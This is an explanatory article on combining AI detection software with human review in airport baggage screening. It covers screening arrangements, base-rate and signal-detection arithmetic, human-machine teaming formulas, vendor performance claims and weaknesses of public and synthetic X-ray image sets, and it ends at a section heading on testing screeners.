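# Human review of AI baggage and security screening: what screeners catch, what they miss and what remote review adds

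## How software and people share the inspection of a bag

Baggage screening is the inspection of luggage for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items before it goes aboard an aircraft. Airports do most of it with X-ray images. For decades a security officer, the screener, looked at the image of each bag and decided whether the bag could go through or needed a search. Software in the scanner now does part of that work by marking places in the image that may show something dangerous. At some airports it also selects which images a person looks at. Screeners do the rest, either beside the lane or in a separate room that receives the images over a network (remote screening).

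What human review can add depends first on which images reach a person and what that person is allowed to do about an alarm. These procedures differ between countries, and between carry-on and checked bags.

### From the scanner to release or search

Cabin bags pass through the scanner in trays on a belt. The British company Smiths Detection makes one widely sold checkpoint scanner. Its belt moves at 0.2 metres per second and carries 850 to 900 trays an hour, or about one every four seconds, a company director told the trade journalist Bahic in *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*. As each bag passes through, an explosives detection system (software that looks for material that could be explosive) checks the scan and draws a coloured frame around anything suspect.

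The screener then searches the image for guns, knives, improvised bombs and other banned articles, and decides whether the bag is harmless. If it is, the tray continues to the passenger. If the screener finds something or cannot tell, the tray goes to a side track for a secondary search, where an officer tests the bag for traces of explosive and opens it by hand. Countries have different rules for the coloured frames that mark explosives alarms. In some, the screener may judge a framed area harmless and let the bag go, according to *Science & Security* (2019), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich research centre that also sells screener training. In others, every bag with an explosives alarm gets a secondary search.

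A hold bag travels further than a cabin bag, and fewer people see it. At Punta Gorda in Florida, where a new baggage system opened in February 2026, conveyors take each bag from the ticket counter to a scanner. The airport told Airport Improvement (2026), a trade magazine, that nearly 95% of bags then continue towards the aircraft without further screening. An image goes to a resolution room only if the software raises an alarm. Officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US screening agency, study the image there while the bag keeps moving. The conveyor can divert the bag at two points, so officers get a second chance to clear it before it reaches the search area. If they don't clear it, an officer in the search area scans the tag, calls up the image and opens the bag.

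Out of every 1,000 bags, about 50 set off an alarm. Officers in the resolution room dismiss at least four in five of these alarms after viewing the images on screen, which leaves fewer than 10 bags, or under 1%, for officers to inspect by hand. Nobody looks at the images of the roughly 950 bags that set off no alarm.

European airports use a similar sequence. In *Assessing the Impact of ECAC3 on Baggage Handling Systems*, a white paper from the conveyor maker BEUMER, Oftring (2024) describes three levels: an automatic scanner, an operator with 60 seconds to judge the image, and a manual check. According to Oftring, newer scanners clear about 80% of bags by themselves, compared with 70% for older ones. At 1,500 bags an hour, an 80% clearance rate leaves operators with 300 images an hour. The Florida rate of 95% may be higher because of different machines, settings or dates. Neither number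 is an independent measurement, but at either rate most hold bags fly without a person having seen inside them.

### Flat images, 3D images and what the software looks for

An ordinary X-ray scanner sends a beam through the bag and records how much gets through at each point, producing a flat picture in which objects overlap. Older machines show a single view. Multi-view machines show the bag from two directions, which helps when an object is hard to recognise from one side. Computed tomography (CT) takes hundreds of views around the bag and calculates a three-dimensional image from them. The screener can rotate this image and, on most systems, look through it slice by slice. CT also gives the software more data, and CASRA rates CT's explosives detection above that of multi-view machines. The screener's job changes too. Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2018) reported that regulators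 and airports were debating how much retraining people used to flat images need before they start on 3D ones.

Software detects explosives mainly by their material. It estimates a substance's density and effective atomic number (roughly, how heavy its atoms are on average) from how the substance absorbs X-rays, then compares both with the known values for explosives. Some harmless substances have similar values, so the method produces false alarms however well the machine works.

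Guns and knives require a different method because steel is common in suitcases. Automated prohibited items detection (APIDS) recognises objects chiefly by shape. Developers train a neural network on large numbers of X-ray images until it can pick out the outline and texture of a firearm or a blade, and the software then frames the object on the screen. The two methods can overlap. Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer, told Bahic that its models combine shape with density and atomic number.

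The difference affects what a person can usefully check. A screener can judge from the image whether a framed object is a knife, but nobody can see chemical composition. *Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening*, by the consultancy Point FWD, gives this as the reason many countries forbid screeners to dismiss explosives alarms from the image. Yet the officers in Florida routinely dismiss such alarms with the help of 3D images, so regulators plainly disagree about how far the argument applies.

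### Four working arrangements

Detection software can alarm on a harmless bag (a false alarm) or fail to alarm on a bag that contains a prohibited item (a miss). The table shows who sees what under each arrangement and which of these errors a person can correct.

| Arrangement | Bag with an alarm | Bag without an alarm | Machine errors a person could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener views every image, with alarms marked | Screener inspects the image and may dismiss the alarm | Screener inspects the image | False alarms and misses |
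| Automated decision | Goes straight to a physical search | Depends on the site: a screener inspects the image, or the bag goes on unseen | False alarms, but only by searching the bag; misses only if someone views the remaining images |
| Alarm-only viewing | Screener inspects the image and may dismiss the alarm | Goes on unseen | False alarms; no misses |
| Screener views only what the machine cleared | Goes straight to a physical search | Screener inspects the image | Misses; false alarms only by searching the bag |

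On-screen alarm resolution is the industry term for a screener dismissing an alarm after examining the image. It spares passengers and staff many needless searches, but it also lets a screener clear a bag that the machine correctly flagged. Automated decision prevents that mistake, but every false alarm then leads to a search. In cabin screening, it often takes the form shown in the last row. Bags with an explosives alarm go to the search table, and screeners check the other images for guns and knives, which explosives software is not designed to detect.

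Punta Gorda uses alarm-only viewing, also known as "image on alarm", for hold bags, and vendors now offer it for cabin bags. If the software misses a prohibited item, no reviewer sees the image unless the software raises an alarm on something else in the same bag. Without that alarm, the reviewer's skill makes no difference to whether the bag is stopped.

A little algebra shows what each arrangement does to detection. Let *h* be the share of prohibited items on which the machine alarms, *c* the share of those correct alarms that the screener accepts, and *m* the share of the machine's misses that the screener finds. If every bag sent to search gives up its item, person and machine together detect

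*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *m*.

Automated decision sets *c* to 1, and alarm-only viewing sets *m* to 0. As an invented example, suppose 100 bags each contain a prohibited item. The machine alarms on 80 of them, and the screener accepts 90% of those alarms (*c* = 0.9) and finds a quarter of the 20 items the machine misses (*m* = 0.25). A screener who views every bag then stops 72 + 5 = 77 bags, while one who views only the alarmed bags stops 72. Automated decision stops 80 bags if nobody views the rest and 85 if a screener does. Adding a person who can overrule the machine can therefore result in fewer detections than using the machine alone, depending on the real values of *c* and *m*.

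Researchers who have tested screeners tend to favour removing their power to overrule the software's alarms, at least for explosives. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) advises airports to consider automated decision instead of on-screen resolution. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) goes further and recommends a secondary search after every explosives alarm.

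The consultancy Point FWD expects alarm-only viewing to reduce the number of screeners airports need. Screeners would see fewer images, each with a marked region, and so analyse them faster and with more focus. Point FWD says bags should be cleared automatically only if explosives detection and APIDS together cover every category of threat. In Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence*, Bruno Faviero, co-founder of the detection company Synapse Technology, imagined introducing automation gradually. Software would first flag items for an operator who still views every image, then clear some simple bags alone, and finally pass on only the doubtful ones, which Faviero put at under 5% of bags.

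A single lane can also combine these arrangements. An airport might search every bag that triggers an explosives alarm, show screeners the alarms for guns and knives, and release all other bags without human review. A system's label therefore means little unless it is clear which alarms the label covers.

### Words for what people do with alarms

In real screening *c* and *m* are not fixed, because people adjust to the machine they work with. Research on the subject uses a small vocabulary, which Huegli and colleagues set out as follows, with made-up examples added here:

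- Hit rate: the share of bags containing a prohibited item that the machine, the screener or the two together flag. Forty flags on 50 bags with a test weapon inside make a hit rate of 80%.
- False alarm rate: the share of harmless bags flagged. Ten flags on 100 harmless bags make 10%.
- Compliance: how often a screener flags a bag when the machine has alarmed, rightly or wrongly. A screener who sends 60 of 100 alarmed bags to search has a compliance of 60%.
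- Reliance: how often a screener passes a bag when the machine has not alarmed. A screener who passes 97 of 100 such bags has a reliance of 97%.
- Cry-wolf effect: ignoring correct alarms after many false ones. After a morning of frames around harmless objects, a screener clicks away the frame around a real explosive.
- Automation bias: using the machine's verdict in place of one's own inspection. A screener sees no frame, glances at the image and passes a bag with a visible knife in it.

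Neither high compliance nor high reliance shows by itself that a screener is performing well. A screener who accepts every alarm also accepts the false ones. Almost every bag without an alarm is harmless, so a screener who passes nearly all of them is nearly always right, and the score barely reflects the rare bag that contains a threat.

Huegli and colleagues trace the two failures to different experiences with the machine. People who see frequent false alarms learn to discount alarms. When the machine has a high hit rate, people learn to treat a bag without a frame as safe, because they rarely see one that contains a prohibited item. Prohibited items are so rare at real checkpoints that the same machine can have both effects, and both grow when the images are hard to judge. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, treats the danger as a training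 matter. Its *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) tells airports to warn screeners against relying too much on the box around an alarm.

### What is in use in 2026

Detecting explosives by their material is well established for hold baggage, where CASRA calls it the standard, and is spreading at checkpoints along with CT. TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 US airports by 6 July 2026, a spokesperson told AFAR for *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*. This figure does not show how many of the scanners run software that recognises guns and knives.

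APIDS is much newer. The European Commission (2023) added it to the permitted ways of screening cabin baggage, but only alongside an explosives detection system. The next year, the Dutch national security authority approved Smiths Detection's product (Smiths Detection, 2024). Europe-wide test results followed in 2026 from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that runs a shared laboratory programme for security equipment. ECAC's July list (ECAC, 2026) has two developers, both at Standard 1. SeeTrue, whose software runs on a CT scanner from Analogic and Rapiscan, joined the list in January, and Smiths Detection, which uses its own scanner, joined in April.

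SeeTrue (2026) announced an "ECAC certification" in January, and Smiths Detection (2026) announced one in April. However, ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and national authorities decide what airports may use. The European Commission does make equipment automatically eligible for EU approval once it passes, but the result applies only to the configuration tested, including the algorithm version and the tray model.

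Smiths presents its result as opening the way to alarm-only viewing of cabin bags. The company's statement, carried in SecurityWorldMarket's *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage screening* (2026), says the software lets operators "bypass routine image review". The company also refers to "defined prohibited items", and software that looks for set categories will not flag an odd object outside them, which a screener who views every image can notice.

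Frankfurt Airport has the largest announced European installation and uses the software more cautiously. It now runs APIDS on more than 50 Smiths CT scanners across all its terminals, which its operator, Fraport, says is a European first. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes software that helps staff evaluate images but leaves the final decision to the people at the checkpoint. It does not mention images that no person sees.

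In hold baggage screening, the algorithm is new, but alarm-only viewing was already routine. Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands put a Smiths system into service on 1 July 2026 and calls itself the world's first airport to use AI-driven hold baggage screening. Passenger Terminal Today (2026) reports that the system adds a trainable detection layer to an existing CT scanner and handles more than 1,800 bags an hour. The companies say it detects more accurately and gives fewer false alarms, but the report gives no figures for either. They also call the algorithms "self-learning". Because ECAC's results hold only for the configuration tested, this should mean that engineers retrain the software and submit the new version for testing, not that the scanner changes its own behaviour between flights.

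Outside observers are more reserved than the vendors. A February 2026 study, summarised in EU Global Threats' *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), found that automated weapons detection is getting closer but is held back by a shortage of training data and unclear standards for testing performance. Methods for supervising screeners are also unfinished. Airports test screeners at work with threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. In February, an ECAC (2026) task force added to its programme a concept paper on how this should work when screeners see only the images on which software has alarmed. Two months later, Smiths announced that its product was ready for such alarm-only screening.

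## Why a small error rate still leaves work for people: the arithmetic

Alarm-only viewing saves labour because weapons are rare and good software misses few of them. Their rarity also makes nearly every alarm false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000,000 bags pass through a machine and 10 contain a weapon. The machine has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Machine alarms | Machine stays silent | Total |
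|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a weapon | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless bags | about 50,000 | about 950,000 | 999,990 |

Catching nine weapons out of ten is a good result, but the nine correct alarms come with about 50,000 false ones. Officers who open every alarmed bag find a weapon about once in 5,600 searches.

The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value. Write *p* for prevalence (the share of all bags that contain a prohibited item) and *f* for the machine's false alarm rate, with *h* still its hit rate. Then

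positive predictive value = *h* × *p* / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

In the million-bag example, only 0.018% of alarms are correct, mainly because *p* is so small. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) uses a hypothetical cargo scanner with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, but with 100 threats among 10,100 items. About 15% of that scanner's alarms are correct, more than 800 times the share in the million-bag example. For half the alarms to be correct at one weapon per 100,000 bags, the machine could raise only nine false alarms in a million bags.

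The absence of an alarm is far more reliable than an alarm, partly because few passengers carry weapons. A bag picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a weapon, and a bag that raises no alarm has a chance of about 1 in 950,000.

If a person takes 12 seconds to review each image, checking the alarms takes about 167 hours, and those bags contain nine weapons. Checking the cleared bags takes about 3,170 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, and finds at most one weapon. If reviewers would spot a quarter of the weapons in cleared bags, they would spend about 12,700 hours for each one they found.

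The comparison is a little unfair to human review of cleared bags. The example has only one kind of target, while a real screener also looks for things the software was not built to recognise. And where screeners already view every cabin bag, the 3,170 hours are already part of their work.

### Firearms at US checkpoints

The invented rate of ten weapons per million bags is close to what American officers find. In 2024 officers stopped 6,678 firearms at checkpoints and screened 904 million passengers, according to TSA (2025). That is 7.4 firearms per million passengers, or one for every 135,000. Passengers often carry more than one item, so the rate per item is lower. Officers screened over 2 billion carry-on items, according to the same review, which works out to at most 3.3 firearms per million items.

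If the invented machine scanned those passengers' bags, with one scan per passenger, it would alarm correctly on about 6,000 of the firearms and falsely on about 45 million passengers' bags, so one alarm in 7,500 would be correct. With one scan per carry-on item, false alarms would rise to about 100 million and the share of correct alarms would fall to one in 16,600.

The rate changes little from year to year. TSA (2025) also reports 6,737 firearms and about 858.6 million people screened for 2023, or 7.8 per million. For 2025, a weaker source, the immigration-services site QuickFiling, puts the firearm count at 6,669. Fox Business' *Americans shatter air travel record in 2025* cites an analysis by the motoring club AAA Northeast that counted just over 904 million travellers. The rate for 2025 is therefore 7.4 per million again.

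These counts include only firearms that officers found, so the true prevalence is higher by an unknown amount. Even if officers found only one firearm in ten, only about one in 750 of the machine's alarms would be correct. The counts also exclude knives and other prohibited items. Including them would raise the share of correct alarms, but most alarms would be correct only if these items were thousands of times more common than guns.

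### What a reviewer can do to the hit rate

With *c* again the share of correct alarms that the screener accepts, alarm-only viewing gives

team hit rate = *h* × *c*.

Since *c* cannot be more than 1, the team can never detect more than the machine alone. If *h* and *c* are both 90%, the team's hit rate is 81%.

In return, the airport does fewer searches. Cazares adds a second stage to the imaginary cargo scanner, which accepts 88 of the 90 correct alarms and only 25 of the 500 false ones. The overall hit rate falls from 90% to 88%, while the positive predictive value rises from 15% to 78%. A second stage of the same quality would help less with the million bags. It would leave about 2,500 false alarms, and only one in 285 of the remaining alarms would be correct.

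Checking cleared bags works the other way. Suppose every alarm stands and a screener looks at the rest. Then

team hit rate = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m*,

where *m* is again the share of the machine's misses that the screener finds, or the catch rate on machine misses. This can only raise the hit rate, but the room for improvement is small. With *h* at 90%, ten extra points of *m* add one point to the team's total.

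When the screener views every image and can also dismiss alarms, the team detects more than the machine alone only if the screener catches more of the machine's misses than they dismiss correct alarms, so *m* must exceed (1 − *c*) × *h* / (1 − *h*). For a machine with a 90% hit rate, the last factor, *h* / (1 − *h*), is nine. A screener who wrongly dismisses 3% of correct alarms must therefore catch 27% of the machine's misses to match the machine alone. A better machine makes this harder, since the factor rises to 19 at a 95% hit rate.

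Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a general version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*. Under any rule that keeps the verdict when person and machine agree, the team is more accurate than either alone only if the verdict it adopts is right in most disagreements, both when that verdict is the person's and when it is the machine's.

The theorem concerns overall accuracy, which is a poor goal for bag screening because it treats a missed gun and a needless bag search as equal mistakes. The hypothetical machine classifies 95% of bags correctly. A screener who dismissed every alarm without looking would raise that to 99.999% and find no weapons. Campagner and colleagues show that requiring both parties to flag a case can improve accuracy when prevalence is low, but for the same reason, that result alone should not persuade an airport to adopt the rule.

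### When person and machine miss the same items

A screener's ordinary hit rate is a fair value for *m* only if the weapons the machine misses are no harder for people to spot than other weapons. The software and the screener work from the same X-ray data, so an item that is hard for one may well be hard for the other.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, give the formula that links this overlap to the chance of a joint error. For bags that contain a weapon, let *a* be the machine's miss rate, *b* the screener's miss rate and *r* the correlation between their misses. Then

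share that both miss = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) × *b* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose the machine misses 10% of weapons and a screener working alone misses 20%. The table shows how much the screener adds at different correlations between their misses, assuming nobody overrules an alarm.

| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Catch rate on machine misses | Team hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 80% | 98.0% |
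| 0.3 | 5.6% | 44% | 94.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 20% | 92.0% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |

The screener is equally skilled in every row, but in the bottom row the screener misses every weapon the machine misses, so the second look adds nothing. This makes it worth measuring, on real bags, how much real screeners and the machine overlap in what they miss. Overlap does some good when the screener only confirms alarms, because a screener who finds the same items easy to spot will accept more of the machine's correct alarms.

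Overlap can also mislead the screener. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the machine's signal as independent of their own when the two are correlated, and finds conditions in which the machine's help makes their decisions worse. In baggage screening, the same dark shape may catch the screener's eye and lead the software to put a frame around it. The frame then adds little evidence, and a screener who counts it as separate confirmation will be too sure.

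### Sensitivity and the threshold

The error rates used so far can change, because both people and machines can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off, and Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain how it applies to screeners in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Each image provides some amount of evidence that the bag contains a prohibited item. Bags with such items produce more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the ranges overlap. The screener flags a bag when the evidence passes a threshold, which researchers call the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

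Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two groups are, whatever the threshold. It is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2). An example by Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why this is useful. One person recognises 84% of faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. Another scores 98% and 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2. They differ in how readily they answer yes.

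The invented machine has a d′ of 2.9, which is high. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns (2022) collected published values for diagnostic tests, from polygraphs to tornado forecasts. Common tests score between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. A detector needs a d′ above 4.5 to get both error rates down to 1%. Even that detector would raise 10,000 false alarms when screening the million bags with their ten weapons.

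Where the threshold belongs depends on prevalence and on what each error costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule. Flag a bag when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bag with a weapon as from a harmless one, with

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The best value of β rises as weapons become rarer and falls as a miss becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm. The hypothetical machine's 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate correspond to a β of about 1.7. If one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon, that setting is right only if missing a weapon is about 59,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An authority that considers a miss even worse than that should accept more false alarms.

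The bell curves are a simplification that needs correcting for screeners. Sterchi and colleagues analysed 31 professional screeners who inspected the same kind of images twice, once normally and once with instructions to flag bags more readily. Their d′ fell when they flagged more readily, although their skill had presumably not changed, so relying on d′ alone can make a change in caution look like a change in skill. In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision. The results fitted a model in which evidence from bags with prohibited items is about twice as spread out as evidence from harmless bags, perhaps because some items are much harder to detect than others. The researchers recommend always reporting a second measure, d_a, which allows for the wider spread.

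### The best that two judges can do

If two judges have independent evidence, share all of it and weigh it perfectly, their combined sensitivity is

√(d′₁² + d′₂²).

A machine at 2.9 and a screener at 2 could reach 3.5 together. With false alarms held at 5%, the hit rate would rise from the machine's 90% to about 97%. But screeners usually see a frame or no frame, and not the strength of the software's evidence. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much this loses and fitted a formula to the results:

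√(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂).

The same pair then reaches only about 3.3, or a hit rate of 95%. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, a machine at 2 and a person at 1 reach at best 2.06 together, so the person adds almost nothing. All of these figures are upper limits because they assume independent evidence.

Under the contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985, a screener using a yes-or-no alarm should keep two thresholds, a low one for bags with an alarm and a high one for bags without. The best settings multiply the ordinary β by *f* / *h* when there is an alarm and by (1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*) when there isn't. For the invented machine, the screener divides β by 18 with an alarm and multiplies it by 9.5 without one. The screener should therefore require 171 times as much evidence for a bag without an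 alarm, because a bag with an alarm is 171 times as likely to contain a weapon.

Suppose an ideal screener with a d′ of 2 views all million images, under the same assumption that a miss is as bad as 59,000 false alarms. The screener accepts 98.5% of the machine's correct alarms and 57% of its false ones. Among the bags the machine doesn't flag, the screener finds 35% of the weapons and flags under 1% of the harmless bags. Together, the screener and machine have a hit rate of 92% and a false alarm rate of 3.7%, both better than the machine's alone. A screener who ignored the alarms and used a single threshold would have a hit rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 10%, both worse than the machine's.

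Meyer and Kuchar found that a person working with a very good aid does worse than the aid alone if they give it too little weight, and can do worse than they would alone if they trust a weak aid too much. In laboratory tasks, people usually shift their thresholds less than they should in response to an aid. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) found that their choices look like a mixture of shifting the threshold and deferring to the aid.

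A person and a machine can also judge each bag separately, with a second person settling any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this procedure with giving people the machine's advice. If the machine finds 90% of weapons, each person finds 80%, and their errors are independent, the procedure finds 93%. In the paper's model, advice works better when the machine is more accurate than people and they accept its advice freely, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad. When people are more accurate, the tie-breaker procedure usually works better.

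### Reviewing images or moving the machine's threshold

An airport may be able to get more detections, or fewer searches, without human reviewers by changing the machine's alarm threshold. Cazares notes that lowering the threshold raises the machine's hit rate and false alarm rate and lowers its positive predictive value. The table applies this to the million bags, with the machine's d′ held at 2.9, and compares the results with human review. The screeners' error rates are invented too.

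| Arrangement | Weapons found, of 10 | Harmless bags searched | Viewing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, original threshold | 9.0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Machine alone, higher threshold | 8.1 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Screener confirms alarms, accepting 90% of correct and 20% of false ones | 8.1 | 10,000 | 167 |
| Machine alone, slightly lower threshold | 9.25 | 68,500 | 0 |
| Alarms stand; screener checks cleared bags, finding 25% of misses and flagging 2% of harmless bags | 9.25 | 69,000 | 3,170 |
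| Machine alone, much lower threshold | 9.5 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Ideal screener views every image and shifts threshold | 9.2 | 36,500 | 3,330 |

Having a screener confirm alarms is a good way to cut searches. It loses the same number of weapons as raising the threshold but leaves half as many harmless bags to open. Each search avoided takes about a minute of viewing, and opening a bag by hand is likely to take longer. Neither method suits an airport that cannot accept the loss of nearly one weapon in ten.

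On these numbers, a reviewer who checks cleared bags spends 3,170 hours to get a result the airport could have had without review, by slightly changing the machine's setting. To do better than that change, a reviewer who finds a quarter of the weapons the machine missed must flag fewer than 2% of harmless bags. One who finds half of them can flag about 5%. The ideal screener does lead to fewer searches than a machine set to find as many weapons, but each search avoided takes around seven minutes of viewing.

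The case for moving the threshold is weaker if the software's evidence has the same uneven spread that Sterchi and colleagues found in people. It may not, but if it does, raising the machine's hit rate to 95% would mean searching about 179,000 harmless bags instead of 100,000. Catching the last few weapons would require the most extra searches, and a reviewer who judges those images differently from the software would be more useful. A lower threshold also doesn't help with an object the software was never trained to recognise. Airports may not be free to change the setting anyway, since ECAC's test results apply only to the configuration its laboratories tested.

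## How often the machine errs, and how often an unaided screener does

The hypothetical machine in the last section found 90% of weapons and raised an alarm on 5% of harmless bags. Real rates are harder to find because authorities keep official test results secret. Most public numbers for the software come from researchers who work closely with airports or from the companies that sell it. Screeners' performance is better documented because many airports test them at work, but those records cover what screeners find and almost never how often they stop a harmless bag.

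### Explosives detection systems

Huegli and colleagues put the hit rate of multi-view explosives detection at 75–90% and its false alarm rate at 6–20%. These rates are for cabin baggage machines that meet the European Standard C2, which lets passengers leave laptops, but not liquids, in their bags. The figures come from studies published in 2015 and 2018, so they describe machines that are now around ten years old.

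Part of the spread may come from where each manufacturer sets the alarm threshold. A machine with a 75% hit rate and a 6% false alarm rate has a d′ of 2.2, and one with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate has a d′ of 2.1. If the low hit rates go with the low false alarm rates, machines at the two ends of the range are about equally good at telling explosives from harmless material, and one alarms more readily. Both values are well below the invented machine's 2.9.

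At 900 trays an hour, a false alarm rate of 6% gives the people at the lane 54 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 20% gives them 180, or one every 20 seconds. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) calls it impractical to send 20% of bags to a secondary search. Computer simulations suggest that a checkpoint can search about 5% of bags without extra staff.

According to somewhat newer figures in the same newsletter, C2 machines then in use found 80–90% of explosives with about 20% false alarms, and some with updated algorithms found more than 80% with under 10%. For CT, airports and manufacturers told CASRA to expect false alarm rates "possibly below 5%", at least in the near future. They had an interest in the answer, and their forecast didn't include a hit rate. Five years later, measured rates for CT at checkpoints still don't appear to be public.

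Official tests don't fill the gap. An older report by the US National Academies lists what a scanner had to achieve for certification by the Federal Aviation Administration, which was then in charge. It gives the minimum speed, 450 bags an hour, but puts the letters X and Y in place of the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate. Europe doesn't publish these rates today either. ECAC's public equipment lists name the products that met a standard but leave out how well they performed.

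### Guns, knives and the sellers' own figures

CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), funded by the Swiss civil aviation office, is the fullest public survey of APIDS, the software that recognises objects by shape. CASRA sent companies a questionnaire, interviewed them where answers were unclear, and reported on ten. Those that gave figures claimed hit rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost every category of item. They reported false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%, averaging below 5%.

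Little public company-level data supports those ranges. Nuctech gave a hit rate of 85–98%, and Rapiscan gave minimum rates of 80–90%, depending on the item. Smiths Detection described its rate only as "high and at least comparable to human operators". The other seven companies have no public hit rate, in some cases perhaps because they asked for confidentiality. Rapiscan's and Smiths' answers date from CASRA's first survey in 2021, as neither company sent an update.

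CASRA warns against comparing the rates, because each company chose its own test items. Some used thousands of images of real baggage, and others mixed real images with artificial ones. The same software scores higher on easier items. When installing the software at an airport, some companies run an acceptance test there with real prohibited items, while others skip it and trust that the software will work as it did before.

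Three years later, the situation had improved less than the marketing suggests. The February 2026 study summarised by EU Global Threats found that outsiders still had difficulty verifying vendors' claims. Training images are especially hard to get for objects that rarely turn up in baggage. The study's main proposal is a shared European library of X-ray images for training and testing. It also recommends that experts on firearms trafficking help keep the test standards up to date, because a product could otherwise keep passing a test that no longer resembles what smugglers carry.

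A place on ECAC's list is the nearest thing to independent verification, but it goes out of date quickly. The ECAC entry for Smiths' software has two versions of the algorithm and three notification dates between 10 April and 28 July 2026. Even if ECAC published a hit rate, an airport would need to know which version it was running to tell whether the rate applied.

### Why public image sets flatter the software

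Academic researchers usually can't get images from checkpoints, so they train and compare their networks on collections that anyone can download. Scores on these collections are often high, but they are a poor guide to an airport's error rates for several reasons.

Most researchers report average precision, which summarises how the share of correct alarms changes as the software finds more of the prohibited items. That share depends on how many of the images contain a prohibited item. If half of them do, 95% of the invented machine's alarms are correct, compared with 0.018% for the million bags. Some collections contain no harmless bags, so they can't be used to measure how often software would stop an innocent passenger. All 8,885 images in OPIXray, which Chinese researchers released in 2020, contain a prohibited item.

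Another problem is that test images can be too similar to the training images. Researchers commonly divide one collection at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest, so both sets come from the same scanners and may show the same physical objects. An airport's scanner can differ even in the colours it uses. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) explains that scanners that measure more than one X-ray energy assign colours to materials from a look-up table. A network that has learned one manufacturer's colours may do worse with another's. Moving software between machines of the same model may be less of a problem, since most companies in CASRA's survey said that theirs needs no separate calibration.

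The false alarm rate also depends on what passengers pack, which varies by season and by type of traveler. People at a holiday airport, for example, pack differently from commuters. If a test collection has few harmless bags, or the bags are tidy, it will include fewer of the objects that trigger false alarms in use. A site's false alarm rate therefore has to be measured on that site's own bags.

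### Artificial images, for training and for testing

CASRA reports that developers need hundreds or thousands of images for each category of prohibited item, and someone has to pack and scan the bags. Images of harmless bags are much easier to get because airports produce them all day. To save work, developers can cut a prohibited item out of one scan and merge it into another, creating what CASRA calls a synthetic image. By 2023, some companies had trained on both real and synthetic images, others had used only real ones, and most of the companies could imagine using synthetic images in future.

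Merging images can leave traces, such as an edge that is slightly too clean, and a network could learn to detect these instead of the weapon. If the company also tests the software on merged images, it won't notice the mistake, because the hit rate will be excellent in the laboratory and drop only at the checkpoint, where the images aren't merged. CASRA considered it an open question whether synthetic images can train software to a high hit rate.

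Some developers try to make the merged image as imperfect as a real one. An abstract published by SPIE, the optics and photonics society, describes a method for CT that inserts the object together with the noise and beam hardening it would have caused. Beam hardening is streaking and shading that appear because dense objects absorb the weaker X-rays first. Workshop slides from ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University, describe a trial with freight, which is a different task from baggage. The developers projected weapons into 33,000 images of ordinary cargo for training. In a preliminary test with a few hundred images, the software detected 96% with 3% false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and according to the slides, complex cargo needs an estimated 100,000 training images.

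The US Department of Homeland Security has paid for a public set of 250 synthetic baggage scans that resemble those from TSA's own machines, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. Developers can request the set to build and test algorithms, and the department hopes for fewer false alarms. The scans may help a company check that its software can read TSA's kind of image, but 250 are too few to measure a false alarm rate of a few percent precisely, even if they all showed harmless bags.

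### Testing screeners with projected images

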